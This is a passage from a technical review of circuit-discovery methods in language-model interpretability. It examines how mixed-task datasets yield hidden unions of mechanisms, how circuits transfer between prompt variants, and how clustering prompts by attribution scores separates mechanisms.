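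*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether transfer fails when two mechanisms really are separate, using small transformers trained for the purpose. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Before looking for circuits, the researchers ablated parts of the models. In six models, ablating attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse.

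Circuits found on different samples with the same cue transferred almost perfectly and had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.789. For circuits found on different cues, the overlap was 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The transfer test therefore correctly separated two mechanisms that the researchers already knew were distinct. However, these four-layer models had two cleanly separated rules, whereas tasks in a trained language model usually share at least some components.

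### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues used cross-task faithfulness to find out what standard circuit discovery does with a mixed dataset. They chose four tasks: indirect objects, two-number addition, entity binding (recalling which object is in which box) and sequence completion (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt). Their models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the larger two in versions trained to follow instructions. For each pair of tasks, they

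1. found one circuit on 600 prompts from the first task, one on 600 from the second, and one on 300 from each;
2. kept the top 5% of edges in every circuit;
3. tested each circuit on 200 held-out prompts from each task separately, and never on the mixture.

They left out tasks that a model couldn't do well enough. GPT-2 small got every addition problem wrong and did poorly on entity binding, so it contributes only one pair. Qwen2.5-7B contributes three and Llama-3.1-8B all six. With EAP-IG, the scores were:

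| Model | Tasks (A, B) | A's circuit on A / B | B's circuit on A / B | Mixed circuit on A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, sequences | 0.63 / 0.24 | −0.47 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entity binding, indirect objects | 0.80 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entity binding, sequences | 0.80 / 0.26 | −0.02 / 0.62 | 1.25 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Indirect objects, sequences | 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.46 |
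| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition, entity binding | 0.92 / −0.17 | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition, indirect objects | 0.92 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 1.06 | 0.92 / 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition, sequences | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Entity binding, indirect objects | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.29 / 1.06 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Entity binding, sequences | 0.60 / 0.02 | −0.12 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.81 |
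| Llama-3.1-8B | Indirect objects, sequences | 1.06 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.78 |

Addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B come closest to the toy example. The addition circuit does worse than the empty circuit on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit recovers only 12% of the model's response on addition. Yet the mixed circuit, which is no larger than either, does as well as the dedicated circuit on addition and apparently better on entity binding. (The improvement from 0.60 to 0.70 may be noise. In the bootstrap tests described in the previous section, scores for this task and model could differ by 9–13 percentage points depending on which test prompts the researchers drew.)

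If the two tasks had equal weight, the mixed circuit would score 0.81 overall, the addition circuit 0.38, and the entity-binding circuit 0.36. A researcher who pooled the prompts and required a circuit to recover at least 80% of the model's performance would therefore accept the mixed circuit. The pooled score would not show that this circuit covers two tasks, or that each task's own circuit is useless on the other task.

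### Where the evidence for a union is weaker

In five of the ten pairs, each task's circuit scores below 0.30 on the other task and the mixed circuit scores at least 0.50 on both. These pairs are good evidence that discovery can combine distinct mechanisms. In the other five, at least one task's circuit partly works on the other task. For example, the sequence circuit in Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.55 on addition. The tasks in these pairs may share part of their mechanism, in which case the mixed circuit is only partly a union of distinct mechanisms.

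The weakest case is the mixed circuit for indirect objects and sequence completion in Qwen2.5-7B. It scores 0.46 on sequences, compared with 0.62 for the dedicated sequence circuit. The indirect-object circuit scores 0.47 on sequences without using any sequence prompts, so replacing half the dataset with sequence prompts didn't improve the circuit's performance on them. Rai and colleagues' description of the mixed circuits' scores as comparable to those of dedicated circuits is generous in this case.

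A few other scores are harder to interpret because they exceed 1, meaning the circuit overshoots the full model. Qwen2.5-7B's mixed circuit scores 1.25 on entity binding, compared with 0.80 for the dedicated circuit, so it performs the task more strongly but matches the full model slightly less closely. On indirect objects in Llama-3.1-8B, mixing in addition prompts lowers the score from 1.06 to 0.84, but 0.06 of that drop is the loss of overshoot.

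Rai and colleagues checked their results with two other discovery methods. One was to patch each edge individually, which they did only in GPT-2 small, with 200 prompts per circuit. In that test, the mixed circuit scored 0.84 on indirect objects and 0.46 on sequences, and each dedicated circuit scored 0.15 or less on the other task. The mixed circuit's combination of mechanisms is therefore not an artefact of estimating edge effects from gradients.

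With EAP, the cruder gradient method, seven of nine pairs showed the same pattern. One exception was entity binding and indirect objects in Llama-3.1-8B, where the dedicated circuits already transferred to some extent. The other was addition and entity binding in the same model, a pair that had given a clear union with EAP-IG. With EAP, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly omitted entity binding even though the dataset was balanced. With equal weights its overall score would be about 0.40, low enough for a researcher to suspect that something was missing. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that mixing tasks can produce a hidden union.

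### Which edges the mixed circuit keeps

To see where the mixed circuits' edges came from, Rai and colleagues sorted them by whether they also appeared in the dedicated circuits. Here are four of the 50/50 mixtures, with A and B again standing for the two tasks in the order listed:

| Mixture | In both circuits | In A's only | In B's only | In neither | Mixed circuit's score on A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
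| Addition, entity binding (Llama-3.1-8B, EAP-IG) | 28% | 15% | 55% | 2% | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Addition, entity binding (Llama-3.1-8B, EAP) | 27% | 24% | 46% | 3% | 0.71 / 0.08 |
| Indirect objects, sequences (GPT-2 small, EAP-IG) | 27% | 39% | 32% | 2% | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Indirect objects, sequences (Qwen2.5-7B, EAP-IG) | 28% | 35% | 32% | 5% | 0.88 / 0.46 |

For every mixture and method, 88–99% of the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one dedicated circuit. If the edges were chosen at random, the figure would be at most 10%, since each dedicated circuit has 5% of the model's edges. Both tasks contributed some edges of their own in every case, although the smaller contribution was sometimes only about 3%.

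Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixed circuit combines two mechanisms and isn't a new mechanism shared by the whole dataset. The conclusion is sound, but the edge counts support it less than they may seem to. The model processes each prompt separately, so mixing prompts in a dataset can't make it use a new mechanism. The remaining alternative is that the two tasks already shared a mechanism, and the main evidence against that is that the circuit found for each task doesn't transfer to the other.

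By these counts, the mixed circuits in these experiments contained few edges that matter moderately to both tasks but aren't among the most important for either. Averaging could in principle have produced a misleading circuit made up largely of such edges. Suppose the toy model had a seventh edge with a score of 0.6 on every prompt. It would rank fourth on A alone and fourth on B alone, so neither three-edge circuit would include it. In the balanced mixture it would rank first, because the other six edges would each average 0.5.

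All the circuits for a given model have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit in the first row contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges (the 28% in both and the 15% in addition only). It still scores 0.92 on addition, the same as the complete addition circuit. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary for its score, at least with the entity-binding edges in their place. This is why one circuit can handle both tasks without being larger than the circuit for either task.

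The EAP circuit in the second row shows that edge overlap can be a poor predictor of performance. It contains 73% of the dedicated entity-binding circuit's edges but scores only 0.08 on entity binding, compared with 0.49 for the dedicated circuit. Either the missing edges were crucial or the added ones interfered. Based on the edges alone, one would expect this circuit to be better at entity binding than at addition.

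The edges that appear in both dedicated circuits could belong to a step the two tasks share, or the model could need them for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components overlap even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and a set of multiple-choice science questions, so a shared component needn't mean a shared algorithm. Conversely, Kisako and colleagues warn that two circuits with little overlap may still depend on the same few important edges.

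An edge found in only one dedicated circuit may not be specific to that circuit's task. Rai and colleagues split one set of prompts in half and found a circuit on each half. The two circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, so about a quarter of each circuit's edges were missing from the other, even though the prompts were of the same kind.

### Changing the proportions

The toy example suggests that omission should become more likely as one task becomes rarer. Rai and colleagues varied the mixture in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total at 600 prompts. They divided the mixed circuit's score on each task by the score of that task's dedicated circuit, so a value of 1 means the two circuits do equally well.

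In GPT-2 small, the relative score on indirect objects was −0.75 when the dataset contained only sequence prompts. It reached 0.88 when 30% of the prompts were about indirect objects, and 1 at 40%. In Llama-3.1-8B with EAP-IG, the scores on both tasks stayed close to 1 across the mixtures, and a task's score collapsed only when the dataset contained none of its prompts. So a circuit can be a hidden union of two mechanisms even when only a minority of the prompts use one of them.

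This fits the third row of the toy table, where a 90/10 dataset still gives a complete union if the circuit can keep six edges. A circuit omits a mechanism only when the mechanism is rare and the limit on edges is tight. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 5% circuit has roughly 50,000 edges, which is apparently enough to cover a minority task. A circuit of a few hundred edges has much less room, but the mixing experiments all used 5% circuits, so they don't show how often smaller ones omit a task. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts use.

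A relative score, which divides a circuit's score by the dedicated circuit's score, can be high because the dedicated circuit is poor. With EAP on Qwen2.5-7B, the dedicated entity-binding circuit scores 0.25, and the circuit found on an equal mixture of entity binding and indirect objects scores 0.62. The mixed circuit's relative score is about 2.5, but it recovers less than two-thirds of the model's response. Hanna and colleagues' scores of 0.61 and 0.2 are also relative, though their dedicated circuits all scored at least 0.85. Papers that report relative scores should also report the undivided ones.

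### Is a union the wrong answer?

One could object that these experiments don't show a failure. The researchers asked for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on a dataset of addition and entity binding. Because the model uses different edges for the two tasks, a correct circuit has to include both sets. A circuit with only one mechanism would have been worse and would have deserved its lower score.

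The usual definitions support this objection. Chen and colleagues describe a task as a distribution of prompts, and say that a circuit implements the task when it performs nearly as well as the full model on prompts from that distribution. The definition does not require the prompts to have anything in common. An even mix of addition and entity binding therefore counts as a task, though an odd one, and the mixed circuit implements it about as well as 5% circuits usually implement other tasks.

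Some researchers build unions of circuits deliberately. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) combines circuits for simple string operations, such as repeating or reversing a string. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform a third operation, echo, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. *CircuitTree* (2026) merges 39 separately discovered circuits into one that transcribes English syllables, which none of them was made to do. Simple unions didn't always work, because circuits could interfere with each other and denser ones could dominate.

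The objection is right about unions. The faithfulness score correctly shows that the circuit is sufficient for the dataset, and the mistake is reading the circuit as a single mechanism. A researcher who does so may try to explain how an addition head works with an entity-binding head, when the model never uses them together. Components that both tasks use are especially confusing, since they may have a different role in each. The size of a union also overstates how many edges the model needs for any one prompt. Hanna and colleagues' large category circuit could be such a union, because its prompts cover things as different as diamonds and cars, but it could also be a single computation that needs many edges.

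The string experiments also make a union of circuits harder to interpret. If two circuits together can do something that neither can do alone, their edges interact, and listing which circuit each edge came from won't fully explain what the union does. To claim that a mixed circuit contains two mechanisms, researchers need to show what each part does on its own prompts.

The objection doesn't excuse a circuit that scores 0.9 because it omits components needed for a tenth of the prompts and fails completely on them. That circuit is wrong for those prompts, so the fault is in the circuit as well as in its interpretation. Scoring each group of prompts separately is enough to reveal the failure.

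Rai and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for one circuit per mechanism instead of one per task. In their mixing experiment, they could do this by separating the prompts again, because they knew which task each one came from. Prompts in an ordinary single-task dataset aren't labeled by mechanism, so researchers have to guess which ones might involve different mechanisms, or group them by their attribution scores.

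## Testing whether the prompts of one task share a mechanism

The prompts in a single-task dataset can differ in length, wording and subject matter, and the model may not process them all the same way. To test this, researchers can treat each kind of prompt as a separate task, find a circuit on it, and run that circuit on the other kinds. Rai and colleagues did this with the four tasks and three models from their mixing experiment.

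### Making variants of a task

The test has five steps:

1. Write several variants of the dataset that keep the task the same but change one property of the prompts.
2. Find a circuit on each variant separately, keeping all the circuits the same size.
3. Run each circuit on held-out prompts from the other variants.
4. Calculate the shortfall, which is how far the borrowed circuit scores below the variant's own circuit.
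5. Compare the shortfall with how much scores vary by chance.

Rai and colleagues changed three kinds of prompt property. To change complexity, they added people to the indirect-object sentences or boxes to the entity-binding lists. To change syntax, they made edits such as reversing the order of the names or asking about a different box. To change the domain, they replaced names with labels such as "Person X", or wrote sums in words. This gave 32 variants: 17 for entity binding, seven for indirect objects, five for addition and three for sequence completion. They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find each circuit, kept 5% of the edges, and compared only variants that differed in a single property.

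If f is the faithfulness score, C(i) the circuit found on variant i, and D(j) the test prompts of variant j, then

shortfall(i→j) = f(C(j), D(j)) − f(C(i), D(j))

A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise limit, which Rai and colleagues took from the bootstrap tests described earlier. Each variant has its own limit, usually a few percentage points, and for each transfer they used the larger of the two variants' limits. They dropped one pair because the full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same on one of its variants, which raised that variant's limit to about 122 points.

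The noise limit covers only the choice of test prompts. It doesn't account for the somewhat different edges a circuit would have if it were found on a fresh sample of the same variant. The limit is probably too strict in another respect, because both circuits run on the same test prompts. An unusual sample will tend to move both scores in the same direction and leave the shortfall much the same. A better control would be to find two circuits on separate samples of one variant and measure how much their scores differ on that variant's test prompts.

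### How often circuits transferred

The test covered 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately:

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

So each variant's circuit could replace the other's in fewer than a third of the pairs. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, because a task with many variants produces more pairs than a task with few. The eight list positions alone give 28 pairs per model. Of the 35 pairs from the other tasks, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and four not at all. Sequence-completion circuits always transferred, so changing the prompts doesn't necessarily change the circuit.

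The counts also don't distinguish small failures from large ones. For addition, the noise limits are only 1.3 to 3.1 points, and two pairs count as one-way transfers even though no borrowed circuit fell short by more than about 3 points. Few researchers would conclude from such a small gap that the model adds in two different ways.

One of the largest failures was in entity binding. Here are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B on lists of eight boxes, where the variants differ only in which box the prompt asks about:

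| Position of the box | That position's own circuit | Circuit for position 1 | Circuit for position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

At the eighth position, the dedicated circuit scores 0.93 and the first-position circuit scores 0.27. (Rai and colleagues' main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but their full results give 0.80.) The first-position circuit still scores 0.68 at the seventh position, so most of the loss comes at the end of the list. The overlap in edges changes much more gradually, from 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions down to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

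### What one-way transfer can show

In the other direction, the eighth-position circuit works at every position, so transfer between the first and eighth positions is one-way. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases the mechanism behind the circuit that transfers may include the other mechanism, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. Circuit size probably explained some of the one-way transfer between Hanna and colleagues' tasks, but it can't be the reason here because all the circuits have the same number of edges.

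A one-way result can also come from a poor circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for three boxes scores only 0.41 on lists of three. The circuit for five boxes scores 1.15 on the same lists, so it easily passes the test. On lists of five, the three-box circuit scores 0.47 and the five-box circuit 0.98, so the three-box circuit fails. But the three-box circuit recovers less than half of the model's response even on its own prompts, so it has probably missed much of the mechanism. Its failure on longer lists is therefore weak evidence that the model handles them differently.

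The shortfall also misses overshoot, because it only counts scores that are too low. The circuit for eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, compared with 1.11 for the dedicated circuit. The eight-box circuit passes, although its response is nearly twice the full model's. If the aim is to explain what the model does, the test should compare how far each score is from 1, and the eight-box circuit would then fail badly.

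One-way transfer therefore shows that two circuits aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show why. To test whether the broader circuit contains the narrower one's mechanism, researchers could run only the edges that the two circuits share, on the prompts of the variant whose own circuit failed to transfer. A high score would suggest that it does. A low score would mean that the broader circuit must be relying on edges that the narrower one lacks.

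### The seven pairs with no transfer

Rai and colleagues reserve their strongest claim, that the model probably uses different mechanisms, for the seven pairs in which both directions failed:

| Variants (A, B) | Model | On A: own circuit / B's circuit | On B: own circuit / A's circuit | Noise limit (points) | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, letter labels | GPT-2 small | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
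| Names, letter labels | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 5.8 | 0.39 |
| Names, letter labels | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| Three people, added sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Box positions 1, 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.52 | 12.2 | 0.45 |
| Box positions 3, 8 | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.39 | 5.8 | 0.46 |
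| Box positions 4, 8 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 5.3 | 0.48 |

The two Qwen2.5-7B pairs about box positions are weaker evidence than the others. At the third position, the borrowed circuit scores 0.96 and the dedicated one 1.08, so the borrowed circuit counts as failing even though it matches the full model more closely. At the fourth position, the shortfall is 5.9 points, only slightly above the noise limit of 5.3.

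The comparison between names and letter labels gives the most consistent result, since each circuit failed on the other's prompts in all three models. Rai and colleagues repeated this comparison in GPT-2 small by patching each edge individually, and the circuits still failed, so errors in estimating edge effects from gradients can't explain the failure. On letter labels, the name circuit scored 0.62, compared with 0.90 for the letter-label circuit. On names, the letter-label circuit scored 0.65, compared with 0.94 for the name circuit.

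It is less clear that this difference comes from replacing names with letters. A letter-label prompt ends with "Person", and the model has to supply "X" or "Y". Since "Person" has already appeared several times, the model could look for what followed it earlier, which it can't do when the prompt ends with "gave a drink to". It is hard to write a variant that differs in exactly one respect. This one was meant to change only the vocabulary, but it also changes the sentence in a way that may require a different computation.

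### Circuits for individual prompts

In these transfer tests, researchers choose in advance which differences between prompts to examine, whereas finding a separate circuit for each prompt lets them look for groups afterwards. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, written with several templates. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also varied by template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, indirect objects and Greater-Than.

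The circuits were large enough to bring the average unfaithfulness below 0.2, except on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where even 6,000 edges weren't enough. Circuits within a group were similar, so noise in single-prompt circuits can't explain the difference between groups. Circuits with little overlap may still be interchangeable, because a model may contain several different circuits that work equally well.

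A circuit that favours the right verb forms on one prompt can favour the wrong ones on another, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. On an agreement prompt that begins "The teachers the", the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, and the circuit found on that prompt gave them 0.07 more. The circuit found on another prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", gave a difference of −0.22 on the "teachers" prompt. The "teachers" circuit transferred fairly well to the "senators" prompt, where it gave a difference of 0.26, compared with 0.34 for that prompt's own circuit and 0.35 for the full model. This is a single pair of prompts, and scores on single prompts are erratic.

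The difference may come from the position of the noun that determines the verb. In the first sentence, that noun is the last word of the prompt, so no attention head needs to bring its number from an earlier position. In the second, the noun is near the beginning, so the model must carry its number forward over several words.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, training a model to be sparser did not make its circuits for different templates more similar. They used models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which most weights are zero, and two Python tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark and distinguishing "else" from "elif". On the quotation-mark task, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, compared with 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance. On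 the other task, the overlap was 0.39 in both models.

Among the weight-sparse models, the overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, from 0.31 to 0.34 on one task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. But circuits for the two tasks also overlapped more with each other. Wu and colleagues think the sparser models may be using each component for more purposes instead of merging several algorithms into one. They leave the question open, but there is no sign that sparsity removes the dependence on templates.

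### The order of the names

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also trace one circuit per prompt, but they use a different method, ACC++, which explains why each attention head attends where it does. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on what earlier components have written at those positions. ACC++ splits each component's output into pieces along the directions that the head's query and key weights respond to. It then removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them. ACC++ needs only a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

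Franco and colleagues applied this to 3,000 indirect-object prompts, with 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, depending on whether the first sentence or clause named the giver or the receiver first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that followed the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they didn't divide cleanly either way. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in four languages grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

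The result for GPT-2 small partly agrees with the transfer test. The model clearly doesn't process the two orders identically, but one circuit can handle both. When Rai and colleagues patched each edge individually, the circuit for receiver-first prompts scored 0.54 on giver-first prompts, compared with 0.94 for the giver-first circuit. The giver-first circuit also scored 0.93 on receiver-first prompts, compared with 0.87 for the receiver-first circuit.

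Much of the difference lies in the signals that components exchange. Both groups of circuits in GPT-2 small use the same name-mover head, but it receives very different signals. When the giver comes first, several heads mark the receiver as the second item in a pair, and the name mover looks for that mark. When the receiver comes first, this cue would point to the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, not conclusive.)

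The groups are least distinct when Franco and colleagues compare only which components each circuit contains, clearer when they compare edges, and clearest when they also compare the direction in which each signal travels. So whether two prompts "share a circuit" partly depends on how finely researchers divide the model. The method is also limited because it selects signals by their effect on attention, not on the final answer, and doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal.

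### Several mechanisms on the same prompt

A circuit made of whole components can hide differences in which neurons matter for different prompts. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama3-8B that had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. But in the middle and later MLP blocks, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

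Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes certain answers slightly more likely. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns that the problem fits, and together they make 158 the most likely answer without carrying out the steps of a general algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic.

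A transfer test on edges between whole components could miss differences inside those components. Two problems may use the same MLP blocks but different neurons within them, and each problem's circuit would then still work on the other. The good transfer between variants of addition therefore doesn't show that the model has a single algorithm for adding.

Entity binding also involves several mechanisms. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, describe three ways for a model to retrieve an item from a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam":

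- Positional: find where in the list the question's subject appears, and return the item at that position.
- Lexical: use the name in the question to find the item bound to it.
- Reflexive: follow a pointer that leads directly to the answer itself.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer comes before the word that the question mentions, as when the question is "Who loves ale?" and the answer is "Ann". A transformer can't carry information backwards from "ale" to "Ann", so it can't use the lexical mechanism.

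To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would give a different answer after patching. In the first prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second prompt, Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about her. They copied the internal signal at the last token from the second prompt into a run on the first. If the signal carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the first prompt's list. If it carries Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the answer, the model should answer "pie".

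In Gemma-2 2B, with lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. A formula that combined all three predicted the model's distribution over answers with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula based on the older view, in which the model identifies one position and returns the item there, scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every answer as equally likely. Giving some weight to neighbouring items as well raised the positional mechanism's score to between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which part of the group the question asked for. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

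This fits with the finding that entity-binding circuits depend on position, but the two results differ in detail. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for the first and last positions don't transfer to each other in either direction, though one might expect them to if both positions rely on the positional mechanism. This isn't a contradiction, because the lists in the transfer test were shorter and the same kind of mechanism could use different edges at each end of a list. It does mean that we can't use circuit transfer to determine which of the three mechanisms a circuit contains.

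The findings of both studies also make it harder to assign each prompt to one mechanism, because several heuristics contribute to a single subtraction and all three retrieval mechanisms can influence the same answer. Dividing the dataset into groups can separate prompts that rely on different mixtures of mechanisms, but it can't separate mechanisms that operate together on every prompt.

### Grouping prompts by their attribution scores

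Rai and colleagues propose adding a grouping step before circuit discovery, so that averaging happens only within each group. They call the general approach data-driven circuit discovery (DCD). Their own version, DCD-Cluster, forms the groups automatically:

1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on every prompt. Each prompt now has a vector with one entry per edge.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges whose absolute scores make up 99% of the total. Set these entries to 1 and the others to 0.
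3. Reduce each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which preserves as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each prompt to the nearest of K centres and adjusts the centres until the groups are stable.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group, giving K circuits.

The groups are only hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism. To test them, Rai and colleagues checked which variants each group contained and how faithful its circuit was on individual held-out prompts. For comparison, they randomly divided the prompts into the same number of groups, with the same sizes.

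When the dataset contained different tasks, the method separated them perfectly in all three models. In GPT-2 small, for example, the indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts formed seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits for sequence completion scored highly on that task and near 0 on almost all indirect-object prompts, and the reverse was true for the indirect-object circuits. Random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits worked on both. The method clearly improves on random grouping, but anyone could tell these tasks apart by reading the prompts, so grouping by wording alone would be a harder comparison to beat.

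The method also did well on the seven pairs of variants with no transfer. All the indirect-object prompts, and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts, ended up in groups dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuit results were less decisive. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth, while random groups produced a boundary in two pairs.

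On the remaining pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random division. For instance, it failed to separate entity-binding lists written with commas from those written with full stops. It also separated some prompts that didn't need separate circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, 199 of the 200 prompts in one group were the simplest kind of sequence, although circuits for all the kinds of sequence transferred to one another. Clustering therefore shows which prompts have similar attribution scores, but researchers still need a transfer test to find out whether a group requires its own circuit.

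The results within tasks also depend on knowing how many groups to look for. Rai and colleagues normally choose the number of groups, K, with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly random points would. On datasets with only two or three variants, the gap statistic chose a median of 10 groups, so they set K to the true number of variants. They used the same K for the random groups, which makes the comparison fair, but the results only show how well the method works when the number of variants is known, and that number is one of the main things a researcher with an unlabeled dataset would need to find out.

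DCD-Cluster also inherits any errors in the attribution scores. If a gradient method underrates an important edge on some prompts, those prompts may end up in the wrong group, and discovery with the same method may then leave the edge out of the circuit too. Across all the variants, every circuit found with EAP-IG scored above 0.3 on its own prompts, but 17 of the 59 found with EAP scored below 0.3, and four of those scored 0 or less. Groups based on attribution scores that produce such poor circuits may reflect little of how the model works.

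### What should a circuit cover?

Rai and colleagues propose looking for one circuit per mechanism. This keeps the main advantage of circuit discovery, a general account of many prompts, without assuming that human task labels match the model's computations. But researchers then have to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, and they have no established way to assign a new prompt to a group. The approach also works best when each prompt relies mainly on one mechanism, which isn't true of the arithmetic and entity-binding examples.

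Franco and colleagues trace a circuit for each prompt, group the circuits, and represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in it. They don't average across prompts before comparing circuits, so averaging can't hide differences between prompts. Each representative is also a circuit traced on a real prompt, whereas an average may combine edges that the model never uses together. But a circuit from one prompt may include details specific to that prompt, and a representative is not very informative for a model like Gemma-2 2B, whose circuits don't form clear groups.

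Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that if the circuit depends on the template, a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of ways. This matters most for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by modifying a circuit, because the change may work on every template tested and fail on others.

The weak point in this argument is the step from unlimited templates to unlimited circuits. The 30 subject-verb templates in GPT-2 small formed only two main groups, and the 30 combinations of wording and name order in Franco and colleagues' experiment also formed two. If new templates mostly fall into existing groups, a few circuits could cover a task quite well. Researchers can't guarantee this from a finite set of templates, but they could estimate how often it fails by keeping some templates out of circuit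 discovery and testing the circuits on those.

Wu and colleagues also ask whether models could be trained to use one circuit for all prompts that people regard as the same task. They see separate circuits for different templates as a sign of redundancy, and suggest that a more intelligent model would compress them into one. That may be true of some tasks, but separate circuits aren't always wasteful. If a model can read the answer from the last word, it doesn't need the longer route it uses when the relevant word is far away.

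Until such models exist, Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This is close to what Rai and colleagues recommend, and it gives researchers something they can measure. But a task then has one circuit by definition, so researchers would instead be testing which prompts belong to the task.

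## Looking for other circuits that score as well

Grouping prompts by the circuit they use assumes that each group has only one circuit. A faithfulness score can't confirm this, because it evaluates one set of edges at a time and a very different set might score just as well. Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits can reach the same faithfulness, but expect one that is also complete to be "relatively unique". Chen and colleagues searched for accurate circuits that shared as few edges as possible, and found many.

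### Penalising edges that earlier circuits used

They worked mainly with DiscoGP, which learns a mask over the model's edges and sets every edge outside the circuit to zero. (They call a circuit that works under these conditions a sheaf.) DiscoGP gives each edge e a probability p(e) of staying in the circuit and adjusts these probabilities to minimise

loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap

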